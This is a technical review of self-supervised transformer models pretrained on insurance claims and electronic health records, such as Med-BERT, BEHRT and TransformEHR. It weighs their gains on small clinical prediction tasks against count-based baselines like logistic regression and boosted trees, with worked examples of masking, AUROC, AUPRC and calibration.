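# Pretrained transformers on insurance claims and electronic health records: what self-supervised pretraining buys for small clinical tasks

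## Medical codes, pretraining and fine-tuning

Hospitals and insurers record much of what happens to a patient as medical codes, which are short standard identifiers for diagnoses, drugs, procedures and laboratory tests. For example, I10 stands for primary hypertension in the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-10). A patient's codes, sorted by date, form a sequence somewhat like a text. Since about 2020, researchers have trained transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, on such sequences from millions of patients. This pretraining needs no labels, because the network learns by predicting parts of a history from other parts. Many papers call the resulting network a foundation model. Researchers then adapt it to one clinical question, such as which people with diabetes will develop heart failure, using the few hundred or few thousand patients for whom they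 know the answer.

Much simpler models, which only count how often each code occurs, also predict well from these records. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how much pretraining adds and whether the gain justifies the extra effort.

### Claims and hospital records

The codes come from insurance claims and electronic health records (EHRs). FDA's guidance *Real-World Data* (2024) defines claims data as the information that insurers receive with a request for payment. Claims list diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs, and they cover a person at every clinic and pharmacy that bills the plan, for as long as the person stays enrolled. They usually contain no test results, so a claim shows that a laboratory measured someone's blood sugar but not the value. An EHR is a hospital's or clinic's record of a patient's care. It includes test results, vital signs and doctors' notes, but it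 generally misses care that the patient received elsewhere.

That second gap is large. *Assessing the quality of electronic health record data* (Lee, Lu and colleagues, 2026) linked one Florida hospital system's records to Medicare claims for the same older patients with type 2 diabetes, about 12,900 a year. The hospital system's records contained 38.3% of the encounters in the claims. They captured 78% of the patients with hypertension in the claims, but only 45% of those with heart failure. The claims had no blood-sugar or body mass index values.

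Claims and hospital records each contain information the other lacks. *Investigation into EHR data coverage in the All of Us Research Program* (Yang, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) compared hospital records with commercial claims for participants in a large US research cohort. Of all the activity in the two sources, 59.4% fell in months when only one of them recorded anything. The claims had more than twice as many procedure codes as the hospital records, and a third fewer drug codes.

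This matters for prediction because a missing code is also information. If a person was enrolled all year and has no claims, they probably had no billed care, whereas an empty year in a hospital's record may only mean that the patient went to another hospital. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models to Unlock Real-World Evidence from Nationwide Medical Claims*, give this difference as a main reason for pretraining their model, ReClaim, on claims. But claims can also be distorted, because providers write them to get paid and payment rules can reward making a patient look sicker.

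### From a history to a sequence

In this example, an invented woman born on 1 January 1960 has eight codes from three visits. Her diagnoses are coded in ICD-10, her drugs in ATC (an international drug classification) and her procedures in CPT (the American billing codes for medical services).

| Visit | Age in days | Code | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 January 2020 | 21,920 | ICD-10 I10 | Primary hypertension |
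| | | ATC C08CA01 | Amlodipine, a blood-pressure drug |
| 5 October 2020 | 22,193 | CPT 83036 | HbA1c test (average blood sugar) |
| | | ICD-10 E11.9 | Type 2 diabetes |
| | | ATC A10BA02 | Metformin, a diabetes drug |
| 14 March 2022 | 22,718 | CPT 93000 | Electrocardiogram |
| | | ICD-10 N18.9 | Chronic kidney disease |
| | | ICD-10 I50.9 | Heart failure |

This is roughly how she would look in claims. A hospital record might add the result of the HbA1c test, say 7.4%.

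Each distinct code becomes a token, an entry in the model's fixed vocabulary. In the Stanford lecture *Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records*, Fries (2025) puts the vocabulary of health records at more than 250,000 codes, against about 50,000 tokens for text. Language models keep their vocabularies small by splitting rare words into pieces, but codes are harder to split this way. Medical models vary widely in how many codes they keep. *Med-BERT* (Rasmy, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) kept about 82,000 diagnosis codes. *A Nationwide Japanese Medical Claims Foundation Model* (Aratake, Tosaki and colleagues, 2026) dropped every code that occurred fewer than 10,000 times, leaving 936 diagnoses and 994 drugs. A smaller vocabulary makes training easier, but it removes rare diseases, which have the fewest labelled patients, from the model's input.

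The vocabulary also limits which datasets a model can be used on. *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (2026) omits CLMBR, a pretrained model from Stanford, from its comparison on asthma patients because CLMBR's diagnoses are mostly in the SNOMED terminology and the patients' diagnoses are in ICD.

Medical records need a separate way to represent time. Neighbouring words in a text are always one step apart, but the invented patient's visits are 273 and then 525 days apart, and the order of codes within a visit may mean little. Rasmy and colleagues give the network each visit's sequence number and the priority of each code within it, but not the time between visits, so the network would treat her two gaps as the same. Aratake and colleagues attach the patient's age in days to every code. Ma and colleagues group codes by month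 and insert extra tokens for elapsed time and for each new year.

The network turns every token into a vector, a list of numbers that it adjusts during training, and adds to it the vector for age or visit. Attention then mixes information between positions. From the vector at position i the network computes a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, each of length d. The weight that position i gives to position j is

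aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

and the output at position i is the weighted sum Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ. The weights at each position add up to 1. The vector for heart failure in 2022 can thus draw heavily on the hypertension code of 2020 and hardly at all on the electrocardiogram next to it, if training has made the query and key match that way. Several such layers, one on top of the other, give each code a vector that depends on the rest of the history.

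### Two ways to pretrain

In masked-code prediction the researcher hides some codes, usually about 15%, and the network estimates them from the codes on both sides. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

L = −Σ log p(xᵢ | the visible codes), summed over the hidden positions i.

Rasmy and colleagues use the masking procedure of BERT, the language model their method is based on. They replace a selected code with a mask marker 80% of the time and with a random code 10% of the time, and leave it unchanged the remaining 10%. The last two cases keep the network from relying on the marker, which never appears in real patient records.

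Masking 15% of eight codes hides about one. Suppose the hidden code is E11.9, type 2 diabetes, and the vocabulary has only four diagnoses. The network gives each a score: 3 for diabetes, 1 for heart failure, 1 for kidney disease and 0 for asthma. These scores are converted to probabilities by exponentiating them (20.09, 2.72, 2.72 and 1) and dividing each result by the sum, 26.52. Diabetes gets 0.757, so the loss is −ln 0.757 = 0.28. A network that had learned nothing would give each diagnosis 0.25, for a loss of 1.39. With the 936 diagnoses of the Japanese model, the loss would start at 6.84. Training then raises the diabetes score in proportion to the missing probability, 0.243, and lowers the other three scores by the same total amount. Over millions of patients, these corrections train the network to predict which codes occur together.

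Next-code prediction uses only the past:

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over every position t.

For the same diabetes code, the network now has the hypertension, the amlodipine and the HbA1c test to go on, but not the metformin, which comes afterwards and all but gives the answer away. If the score for diabetes falls from 3 to 1.5 as a result, its probability is 0.41 and the loss 0.89. The task is harder and closer to what a clinician wants, since nobody has the future codes of a real patient. It also yields a training signal at every position instead of one in seven. Masked-code prediction has the advantage that each vector can take in the whole history, and Fries considers it good for summarising a sequence but poor for generating what comes next. Neither argument settles which makes the better starting point for a small clinical task. (A further option, in a model named MOTOR,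 is to predict how long it will be until various events occur.)

### Small cohorts and what to do with them

Pretraining matters more when labelled patients are scarce, and they often are because the disease is rare. In the hospital database that Rasmy and colleagues used, 0.07% of patients had pancreatic cancer. At that rate, a hospital with 100,000 patients could expect about 70 cases.

Inclusion criteria further reduce the number of patients. Predicting a disease a year ahead requires patients with at least a year of records before the diagnosis. Aratake and colleagues apply this criterion, but half of the patients in their database had records spanning 249 days or less. A careful definition of the outcome may also combine diagnoses with prescriptions, laboratory values and time windows, and each added requirement removes patients.

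Medical codes are also imperfect labels for diagnoses. According to the FDA guidance, definitions based on codes produce both false positives and false negatives. Where these errors matter, someone has to check the records, and having a clinician read charts is expensive.

Fine-tuning is the most common way to use such a cohort. The researcher adds a small output layer to the pretrained network and continues training on the labelled patients, changing all the weights. In the Japanese model, the output layer converts the vector of a special token at the start of the sequence into a probability p that the patient develops the disease. The loss is −log p for a patient who does and −log(1 − p) for one who does not.

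A linear probe runs each patient's record through the pretrained network once, without changing the weights, and fits a logistic regression on the output vector. *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders* (2025) reports that this vector has 768 numbers in CLMBR-T, the transformer version of the Stanford model, so the probe fits 769 coefficients, including the intercept. Fine-tuning adjusts a network that *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (2026) puts at 141 million parameters. With 200 patients, the probe is much less likely to overfit to chance patterns in the sample, but it can only use the information that pretraining put into the vector.

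The from-scratch model has the same architecture as the pretrained one and trains on the same labelled patients, but it starts from random weights. It serves as a control and would not be a practical choice for a cohort of 200.

### The count baseline

The usual rival throws the sequence away. It represents a patient as a row in a table, with one column per code and the number of occurrences in each cell. Gao, Wolpin and colleagues (2025), in *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong*, first merge codes into 388 broader categories of diagnoses and drugs and then count separately for the last year and for everything before it. For category g and time window w, the feature is

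n(g, w) = Σⱼ 1[code j belongs to g and falls in w]

where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. That makes 776 columns. For a prediction on 1 April 2022, the invented patient has a 1 in two recent columns (kidney disease and heart disease), a 1 in four older ones (hypertension, diabetes and the two drugs) and 770 zeros. *EHRSHOT* (2023), a benchmark built on Stanford records, expands the counts with the hierarchy of codes, so that a specific heart-failure code also counts towards heart failure in general. The order of events within a window is gone, and so are the exact gaps.

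Researchers train gradient-boosted trees on this table, commonly with LightGBM or XGBoost. A decision tree splits patients into groups using a few yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the patient has any recent heart-disease code, and assigns a value to each group. Boosting fits a shallow tree, then fits a second one to the remaining errors, and so on, often for a hundred trees or more, and adds up their outputs. Logistic regression on the same counts is an even simpler alternative.

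Researchers partly understand why this is hard to beat. In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) compared trees with neural networks on 45 tables, then altered the data to find out why the trees did better. Smoothing the outcome in the training data made the trees much less accurate but barely affected the networks, which suggests that the networks had not been learning the abrupt patterns. Useless columns also hurt the networks more. Both findings fit medical codes, where a single diagnosis can change the risk sharply and most columns are unrelated to the outcome. A third reason is that a tree splits on one column at a time, which preserves each column's meaning, whereas a standard network treats the data the same way even after a rotation mixes the columns together.

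The Japanese count baseline, however, is far outside the range that Grinsztajn and colleagues tested. They left out tables with fewer than 3,000 rows and tables with more than one column for every ten rows. The baseline has 1,932 columns (one for each code, plus sex and age) and trains on at most 1,000 patients.

More recent evidence on tables in general is less one-sided. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared trees and neural networks on 3,030 datasets. Of these, 1,815 were small enough for TabPFN, a transformer pretrained on millions of synthetic tables. TabPFN did best on 34.5% of this subset, conventional neural networks on 33.9% and boosted trees on 31.6%. The trees tended to do best on tables with skewed columns, such as code counts with many zeros. TabPFN tended to do best on smaller tables, which makes it an alternative to boosted trees for small clinical cohorts.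 All the models ran on default settings, so tuning could change these shares.

Those were tables of many kinds, and none of the networks was given a patient's sequence. Counts are a serious baseline on actual health records too. Gao and colleagues found that LightGBM and TabPFN, each given counts as input, generally outperformed the pretrained CLMBR across eight tasks.

### The two comparisons

Comparing a pretrained model with one trained from scratch isolates the effect of pretraining, because the two have the same architecture and labelled patients and differ only in their starting weights. Aratake and colleagues include a from-scratch model for this reason, and average its results over three random starts to reduce the influence of an unlucky one. However, a very low learning rate suits weights that are already nearly right, and may leave random weights close to where they began. If both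 models use the training schedule that suits the pretrained one, the comparison will overstate the benefit of pretraining.

Comparing a pretrained transformer with a count-based baseline measures the pretrained model's practical value. The two models differ in type and in how they represent the patient, and the transformer has also learned from millions of extra patient histories. If the transformer does better, the comparison therefore can't show that pretraining was the cause, but it does show that a hospital would get better predictions by using the transformer.

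A pretrained transformer can easily beat one trained from scratch and still lose to boosted trees. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the from-scratch transformer scores 0.65 on some task, the pretrained one 0.75 and boosted trees 0.76. Pretraining has helped the transformer a great deal, but the hospital should still use the trees. A paper that reported only the gain of 0.10 would be accurate, but it wouldn't be much help to someone choosing a model.

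### AUROC, AUPRC and calibration

We can define those scores with an example in which 10 of 1,000 patients (1%) develop a disease and a model sorts all 1,000 into three groups by predicted risk.

| Group | Patients | Cases | Predicted risk | Observed frequency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 50 | 5 | 10% | 10% |
| Medium | 150 | 3 | 2% | 2% |
| Low | 800 | 2 | 0.25% | 0.25% |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random patient with the disease ranks above a random patient without it, counting a tie as half. With 10 patients who have the disease and 990 who don't, there are 9,900 pairs to compare. Each patient with the disease in the high group ranks above the 945 healthy patients in the lower groups and ties with 45, which gives 945 + 22.5 = 967.5 points. Each one in the medium group scores 871.5, and each one in the low group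 scores 399. The total is 8,250 points, so the AUROC is 8,250 / 9,900 = 0.83, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

However, 45 of the 50 patients in the high group never get the disease. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, accounts for these false alarms. Precision is the share of flagged patients who are cases, and recall is the share of all cases that are flagged. Flagging the high group gives a precision of 0.10 and finds half the cases. Adding the medium group lowers precision to 0.04 and finds another 30%, and flagging everyone lowers it to 0.01 and finds the last 20%. Weighting each precision by the recall it adds gives an AUPRC of 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.064. Guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the prevalence, here 0.01, so 0.064 is more than six times better than chance, even though most flagged patients are false alarms. Because the AUPRC from guessing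 depends on prevalence, values from tasks with different prevalences are not comparable. In the Japanese data, guessing would give 0.149 for new prescriptions of amlodipine and 0.026 for chronic kidney disease.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies, and in the table it is perfect. It can fail completely without changing AUROC or AUPRC, because both depend only on the ranking. When cases are few, researchers often train on equal numbers of cases and non-cases, as Aratake and colleagues did for their small training sets. If the model in the table had been trained this way, the odds of disease in its training data would have been 1 to 1 instead of 1 to 99, and without a correction every predicted odds would be about 99 times too high. The predicted risks would be roughly 92%, 67% and 20%. AUROC would remain at 0.83 and AUPRC at 0.064, but the model would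 predict about 305 cases among the 1,000 patients, where 10 occur.

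## Med-BERT: the first measurements on small training sets

Rasmy and colleagues made both comparisons for Med-BERT in 2021 and repeated much of the work on small training sets, down to a few hundred patients. Their strongest claim is that pretraining can help as much as having ten times as many labelled patients. They measured this against recurrent neural networks, which need a lot of data. On the smallest training sets, logistic regression did at least as well as Med-BERT.

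### G-BERT and BEHRT

Two earlier models had applied BERT's method to medical codes. *Pre-training of Graph Augmented Transformers for Medication Recommendation* (Shang, Ma and colleagues, 2019) introduced G-BERT, which suggests drugs for hospital patients. Earlier models for this task discarded patients with only one visit. G-BERT pretrains on single visits, so it can use all patients. It learns to recover a visit's diagnoses and drugs, and to predict each from the other. It also mixes the vectors of broader disease and drug categories into each code's vector, so the vector for a rare diagnosis includes information from related diagnoses. But pretraining on single visits can't teach the model how a disease develops over years.

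*BEHRT* (Li, Rao and colleagues, 2020) uses patients' whole histories. It grouped the diagnoses of 1.6 million British patients into 301 diseases and represented each entry as the sum of four vectors, for the disease, the patient's age, the position in the sequence and a marker that alternates between A and B from one visit to the next. After pretraining the network to predict masked codes, Li, Rao and colleagues fine-tuned it to predict all 301 diseases at once, for the next visit or the next 6 or 12 months.

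BEHRT's AUROC of 0.954 for the next visit isn't comparable to the usual AUROC. Li and colleagues ranked the 301 diseases within each patient and then averaged over patients, whereas the usual score ranks patients for one disease. A model can do well on the within-patient version by giving high ranks to common diseases, such as hypertension, and to chronic diseases already in the record, which tend to reappear. For diseases new to the patient, average precision (a version of AUPRC) fell from 0.462 to 0.216.

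The within-patient score also depends heavily on the vocabulary. Yildiz, Nenadic and colleagues (2026), in *Extending BEHRT to UK Biobank*, retrained BEHRT on the hospital records of a large British research cohort. With 43 disease categories, the next-visit AUROC was 0.841 and average precision was 0.375. With 9,217 ICD-10 codes, AUROC rose to 0.953 but average precision fell to 0.045. This is probably because most of the 9,217 codes are rare and easy to rank below the right answer.

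The 2020 paper compared BEHRT with two neural networks of other designs, Deepr and RETAIN, so BEHRT's better performance doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

| | G-BERT (2019) | BEHRT (2020) | Med-BERT (2021) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vocabulary | Under 4,000 diagnoses and drugs | 301 diseases | 82,603 diagnosis codes |
| Pretraining patients | 20,000, from intensive care | 1.6 million, from general practice and hospitals | About 20 million, from over 600 hospitals and clinics |
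| Input besides the code | Broader categories | Age, position, alternating visit marker | Visit number, priority within the visit |
| Pretraining task | Predicting a visit's diagnoses and drugs | Masked codes | Masked codes and prolonged hospital stay |
| Tested on | Recommending drugs | 301 diseases at once | Heart failure and pancreatic cancer |

### How Med-BERT learns

Rasmy and colleagues pretrained Med-BERT on 70% of 28.5 million patients from Cerner Health Facts, a database of US hospital records. The average patient had 8 visits and 15 diagnosis codes. Med-BERT's input includes no drugs, procedures or test results. During pretraining, they hid one code per patient. They also tried shuffling the codes within each visit and found that ordering them by priority had helped very little.

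Med-BERT is small by today's standards, with six layers and about 17 million parameters. It represents each of 82,603 diagnosis codes with a vector of 192 numbers, so these vectors hold 15.9 million of the parameters that pretraining adjusts.

One reason pretraining might help a small cohort is that a small training set lacks many codes. Patients in the Cerner pancreatic cancer cohort have 14 codes each on average, so 500 of them supply about 7,000 codes, many of them repeats. The cohort's vocabulary has 13,071 distinct codes, so at least 6,000 would never occur in the training set. A network trained from scratch would still have random vectors for those codes when they appeared in new patients.

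The second pretraining task is to predict whether a patient ever stayed in hospital for more than seven days, which 15% of patients had done. The labels come from the admission and discharge dates in the record, so they need no manual annotation. The researchers wanted a task that draws on the whole history and isn't specific to one disease. They also tried predicting death and early readmission, but the network quickly passed 99% accuracy on both, which left little to learn. Their main comparisons all use a model pretrained on both the first task and the hospital-stay task, so the contribution of the hospital-stay task is unknown.

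### Three cohorts

The first cohort has 672,647 people with type 2 diabetes, of whom 39,727 developed heart failure. To identify diabetes, the researchers required more than one visit with a diabetes code, plus either a high HbA1c or a diabetes drug. For heart failure, they required repeated heart failure codes, the first at least 30 days after the first diabetes code, and supporting evidence such as a diuretic prescription or a raised blood marker.

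The other two cohorts concern pancreatic cancer in people aged 45 or older with no earlier cancer. One has 29,405 patients from the Cerner hospital records, of whom 11,486 (39%) are cases. That share is far higher than in the hospital database as a whole, so the predicted risks would need correcting before use. The other cohort has 42,721 patients from Truven MarketScan, a database of US insurance claims.

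For the main experiments, the researchers trained on up to about 50,000 patients with diabetes and 20,000 in each pancreatic cancer cohort. They excluded patients in the pretraining data from the test sets. Yildiz and colleagues warn that overlap between pretraining and test patients can inflate results, but their evidence is mixed. Removing the overlap lowered their large model's five-year AUROC only from 0.874 to 0.867. Their small model's AUROC fell from 0.858 to 0.634, but they also report its average precision as 0.634, so one figure may be a misprint.

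### Results with all the labelled patients

Rasmy and colleagues tested three recurrent networks, which process a patient's history step by step and update a running summary. GRU reads forwards, Bi-GRU reads in both directions, and RETAIN adds attention. They trained each network alone and then with Med-BERT's vectors as its input. They also fine-tuned Med-BERT with only a simple output layer, and trained the same network from random weights. The table gives the average AUROC.

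| Model | Heart failure, Cerner | Pancreatic cancer, Cerner | Pancreatic cancer, Truven |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRU | 0.839 | 0.783 | 0.782 |
| GRU on Med-BERT | 0.851 | 0.821 | 0.804 |
| Bi-GRU | 0.828 | 0.761 | 0.768 |
| Bi-GRU on Med-BERT | 0.854 | 0.822 | 0.806 |
| RETAIN | 0.833 | 0.797 | 0.780 |
| RETAIN on Med-BERT | 0.853 | 0.813 | 0.800 |
| Med-BERT, simple output layer | 0.852 | 0.817 | 0.800 |
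| Same network, from scratch | 0.828 | 0.752 | 0.759 |
| Logistic regression | 0.810 | 0.799 | 0.773 |
| Random forest | 0.819 | 0.795 | 0.770 |

Adding Med-BERT to a recurrent network raised AUROC by 1.21 to 6.14 points, where a point is 0.01. The smallest gain was for GRU on heart failure and the largest for Bi-GRU on pancreatic cancer in the Cerner records.

For pancreatic cancer in the Cerner records, pretraining raised the transformer's AUROC by 6.5 points. But the from-scratch transformer had scored 4.8 points below logistic regression, so the pretrained model beat logistic regression by only 1.7 points. For heart failure, the from-scratch transformer already beat both simple models, and pretraining added 2.4 points, for a lead of 3.3 over the random forest.

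The simple models could probably have done better. Their inputs recorded only whether each code was present, with no counts or time windows, and the researchers used the software's default settings. They did not test boosted trees. The from-scratch transformer might also have done better, since the researchers used a very low learning rate, 0.00001, for most of the neural networks.

The researchers also tested a kind of pretraining that takes less compute. It learns one fixed vector per code, as word2vec does for words, so a diabetes code has the same vector in every history. These vectors raised RETAIN's AUROC on the Cerner pancreatic cancer cohort from 0.797 to 0.818, slightly more than Med-BERT did, but Med-BERT helped GRU and Bi-GRU more than the vectors did in all three cohorts. Good code vectors thus seem to provide some of the benefit without a transformer.

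### The tenfold claim

To measure the effect of training size, Rasmy and colleagues drew random samples of increasing size from each training set, ten times per size, and averaged the results. When trained on fewer than 1,000 patients with diabetes, GRU alone barely exceeded an AUROC of 0.65. With Med-BERT added, it reached 0.75 on 500 patients. For pancreatic cancer in the Cerner records, Bi-GRU with Med-BERT reached 0.75 on only 300 patients. The results for RETAIN were less clear. On heart failure, Med-BERT seemed to improve it mainly when the sample exceeded 500 patients.

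The tenfold figure comes from using one of these charts to compare how many training patients a model needs to reach the same AUC with and without Med-BERT. On the Cerner pancreatic cancer cohort, GRU alone needed more than 10,000 patients to reach an AUC of 0.75, while GRU with Med-BERT needed 1,000. In another example, Bi-GRU with Med-BERT did slightly better when trained on 5,000 patients than Bi-GRU alone did when trained on more than 50,000.

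An earlier version of the paper shows how much such numbers depend on the baseline. In the May 2020 preprint, Rasmy and colleagues reported the same ratio at half the size: 500 patients with Med-BERT against more than 5,000 without. The preprint had no logistic regression or random forest baselines, and its gains on the full training sets were larger, at 2.02 to 7.12 points. Between the two versions, the AUROC of GRU alone for heart failure rose from 0.789 to 0.839, and the gain from adding Med-BERT shrank from 3.9 points to 1.2.

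The choice of GRU matters even more. On the cohort behind the tenfold figure, GRU with the full training set scored 0.783, below logistic regression's 0.799. Someone with 1,000 patients and no pretrained model would have no reason to use GRU, so the number of patients GRU needs is a poor measure of how much data Med-BERT would save them.

Logistic regression also did well on the smallest training sets. Rasmy and colleagues report that models with Med-BERT did not outperform it with fewer than 500 patients, but did on every task with more than 1,000. They recommend fine-tuning Med-BERT when there are more than about 500 labelled patients, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that it is particularly effective with only several hundred. With that few patients, Med-BERT improves a recurrent network that otherwise performs poorly, but logistic regression does as well without any pretraining.

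### From hospital records to claims

The Truven cohort tests whether pretraining on hospital records also helps with insurance claims. Patients in the claims data have 19 visits on average, compared with 7 in the hospital data, and all their codes are from ICD-9, the older version of the classification. Med-BERT had already been trained on ICD-9 codes, which made up about two-thirds of its pretraining codes.

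Most of Med-BERT's benefit carried over from Cerner's health records to Truven's insurance claims. On the Truven data, it raised the recurrent networks' scores by 2.0 to 3.8 points, compared with 1.6 to 6.1 on the Cerner pancreatic cancer cohort. With a simple output layer, it beat the same model without pretraining by 4.1 points and logistic regression by 2.7. The researchers first fine-tuned it on thousands of Truven patients, so the results show that the pretrained weights are a useful starting point for claims data. A hospital's finished prediction model might still fail if an insurer used it unchanged.

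### TransformEHR: masking a whole visit

*TransformEHR* (Yang, Mitra and colleagues, 2023) changed the pretraining task. The model predicts every diagnosis of a visit from the earlier visits alone, rather than single codes with the rest of the visit visible. One half of the network, the encoder, processes the history. The other half, the decoder, then generates the next visit's codes one at a time, starting with the main diagnosis and basing each code partly on those already generated. The input also includes demographics and the timing of visits.

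The researchers pretrained on 6.5 million patients of the US veterans' health system and took the labelled patients from a separate 5%. They also pretrained an ordinary BERT on the same 6.5 million and trained another from scratch. One task was to predict pancreatic cancer, with 4,639 cases and 5,089 controls. The cases were diagnosed 12 to 36 months after their last recorded visit, so the test is harder and more useful than predicting a cancer that doctors are already investigating. The other task was to predict intentional self-harm among veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder, 1.9% of whom harmed themselves.

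| Model | Pancreatic cancer, AUROC | Self-harm from last five visits, AUROC | Self-harm from all visits, AUROC | Self-harm from all visits, AUPRC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 0.736 | 0.669 | 0.646 | 0.032 |
| LSTM (a recurrent network) | 0.770 | 0.715 | 0.694 | 0.084 |
| BERT from scratch | 0.773 | 0.718 | 0.725 | 0.110 |
| BERT pretrained | 0.792 | 0.719 | 0.780 | 0.133 |
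| TransformEHR | 0.820 | 0.749 | 0.799 | 0.167 |

Pretraining helped BERT more when the model was given more of each patient's history. Pretraining raised AUROC for self-harm by 5.5 points with all visits (about ten per patient), but by only 0.1 points with the last five.

TransformEHR improved on the pretrained BERT in every column. To find out why, Yang and colleagues changed one component at a time and measured how well each version predicted a future visit's diagnoses. Masking whole visits instead of scattered codes raised AUROC by 2.5 to 3.0 points, adding the decoder raised it by 0.7 to 1.2, and adding timing information raised it by at most 0.4. These tests closely resemble the pretraining task, so the advantage of whole-visit masking could be smaller on other outcomes.

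The paper reports that TransformEHR's AUPRC for predicting self-harm was 422% higher than logistic regression's, but that baseline was weak. Logistic regression's AUPRC was 0.069 with five visits and fell by more than half with the full history, which suggests a poor fit. TransformEHR's lead over the five-visit version is about 140%, which is still large enough to matter in practice. Among the tenth of patients with the highest risk predicted by TransformEHR, 8.8% went on to harm themselves, compared with 3.3% for logistic regression. The study didn't test boosted trees either, and its pancreatic cancer model had nearly 7,000 training patients, so it provides little evidence about cohorts of a few hundred.

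### Fine-tuning on ten to a thousand patients

In *Advancing Pancreatic Cancer Prediction with a Next Visit Token Prediction Head*, He, Rasmy and colleagues (2025) again tested Med-BERT on very small cohorts. They used a second version of the model, which also takes drugs and procedures as input, and changed how it makes the prediction.

Ordinary fine-tuning adds an output layer with random weights, which a handful of patients can't train well. The new method avoids this layer by adding an imaginary next visit, containing one masked code, to the patient's history. The network computes a vector for the masked position, as it did throughout pretraining, and the researchers take the dot product of this vector with the stored vector of each of the eight ICD-10 codes for pancreatic cancer. The highest of the eight scores is the prediction. Fine-tuning then only has to refine whatever the model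 already learned about which histories lead to these codes.

The dataset included 31,243 patients, 12,273 of whom had pancreatic cancer. The researchers tested every model on the same 6,248 patients and averaged AUROC over three runs.

| Training patients | Logistic regression | GRU | Med-BERT, ordinary fine-tuning | Med-BERT, masked next visit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.591 | 0.500 | 0.540 | 0.604 |
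| 50 | 0.611 | 0.524 | 0.687 | 0.715 |
| 100 | 0.637 | 0.547 | 0.715 | 0.745 |
| 200 | 0.672 | 0.579 | 0.729 | 0.780 |
| 500 | 0.716 | 0.576 | 0.752 | 0.782 |
| 1,000 | 0.735 | 0.623 | 0.785 | 0.793 |
| 2,000 | 0.748 | 0.661 | 0.797 | 0.788 |
| 10,000 | 0.786 | 0.772 | 0.822 | 0.814 |
| 21,871 | 0.797 | 0.808 | 0.830 | 0.818 |

The masked visit helped most when labels were scarcest, improving results by roughly 3 to 7 points with training sets of up to 500 patients. Ordinary fine-tuning did better with 2,000 or more patients, which are enough to train the output layer. The fixed format of the masked code may also limit the model at that size.

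These results also revise the 2021 finding on logistic regression. Med-BERT with ordinary fine-tuning now beat it when trained on 20 or more patients, and by 8 points at 100. The new version of Med-BERT reads more kinds of codes, and the researchers fine-tuned it with a learning rate of 0.001, a hundred times the usual rate in 2021. A very low rate could easily leave a new output layer half-trained on a small sample. The researchers didn't test which change improved the results.

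In the table, Med-BERT with ordinary fine-tuning needed about 500 patients to reach an AUROC of 0.75, while GRU needed between 5,000 and 10,000, which supports the tenfold claim. A fairer comparison includes logistic regression, which needed between 2,000 and 3,000 patients, four to six times as many as Med-BERT. With the masked visit, Med-BERT needed between 100 and 200, so logistic regression needed at least ten times as many.

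This is the best evidence of the three Med-BERT papers for pretraining on tiny cohorts, though it covers a single disease. The models also needed more labels than the training sizes suggest. For training sizes up to 1,000 patients, each model used a validation set of the same size, so training on 100 patients required 200 labelled patients. He and colleagues also note that the cohort comes from claims, where the first cancer code often appears only after doctors have confirmed the diagnosis. The codes just before it may therefore reflect the investigation of a suspected cancer, which would make the task easier for every model.

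### Simple disease indicators in six million patients

Beaney, Jha and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing natural language processing representations of coded disease sequences for prediction*, tested how useful a pretrained model's output is without fine-tuning. They pretrained the Med-BERT and BEHRT architectures again, using masked codes only, on the primary care records of 6.3 million people in England with at least two long-term conditions. They also pretrained their own EHR-BERT on these records, which takes in gender, ethnicity, local deprivation and calendar year as well. They then fitted linear probes to predict each patient's outcomes over the following year.

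The simple baseline was a logistic regression on 212 yes-or-no indicators, one for each disease. All the models also received the patient's age, gender, ethnicity and deprivation level. For death among people over 60, emergency department visits and emergency admissions, the logistic regression did about as well as Med-BERT. BEHRT was somewhat better and EHR-BERT was the best, but the differences were small. The transformers had a clearer advantage in predicting hypertension, diabetes and depression, but every model had low average precision for new diagnoses, which occurred in only about 1% of patients.

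The size of the study favours the indicators, because a logistic regression can estimate 212 coefficients very precisely with millions of labelled patients but not with 200. On the other hand, fine-tuning might have improved the transformers. Each transformer took about ten days to pretrain on one graphics processor, while the indicators required no pretraining.

Beaney and colleagues also tried counting how often each disease was recorded. For death and emergency care, the counts did worse than the plain indicators and beat only the model without any disease information. The researchers suspect that repeated codes in British primary care reflect each practice's habits and incentives as much as the patient's health. A logistic regression also assumes that the tenth diabetes code raises the log-odds as much as the first. Boosted trees can give no weight to codes after the first, so they may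 predict better from the same counts.

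## Claims data with a few hundred labelled patients: Ohio and Japan

Rasmy and colleagues pretrained Med-BERT on hospital records and used claims only for fine-tuning. Zeng, Linwood and Liu (2022), in *Pretrained transformer framework on pediatric claims data for population specific tasks*, pretrained on claims. Their model, Claim-PT, did well on two small groups of children in Ohio, but they didn't train the same network from scratch for comparison. Aratake and colleagues made that comparison in Japan for five model sizes. They found that pretraining usually helped and that larger models helped on only some tasks.

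### Claim-PT's two pretraining tasks

The data came from Partners for Kids, a large care organisation for children on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. The paper gives the number of children as over 600,000 in one place, over one million in another and 1,881,020 in its table of datasets. The last figure is the most credible because it fits the table's 19.7 million visits and average of 10.4 per patient. Zeng and colleagues trained on 80% of these patients, or about 1.5 million, and used the rest for validation.

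Claim-PT is tiny, with a single transformer layer and vectors of 100 numbers. It merges each visit's codes into one vector by max pooling, which keeps the largest value at each position, so attention works on visits instead of single codes.

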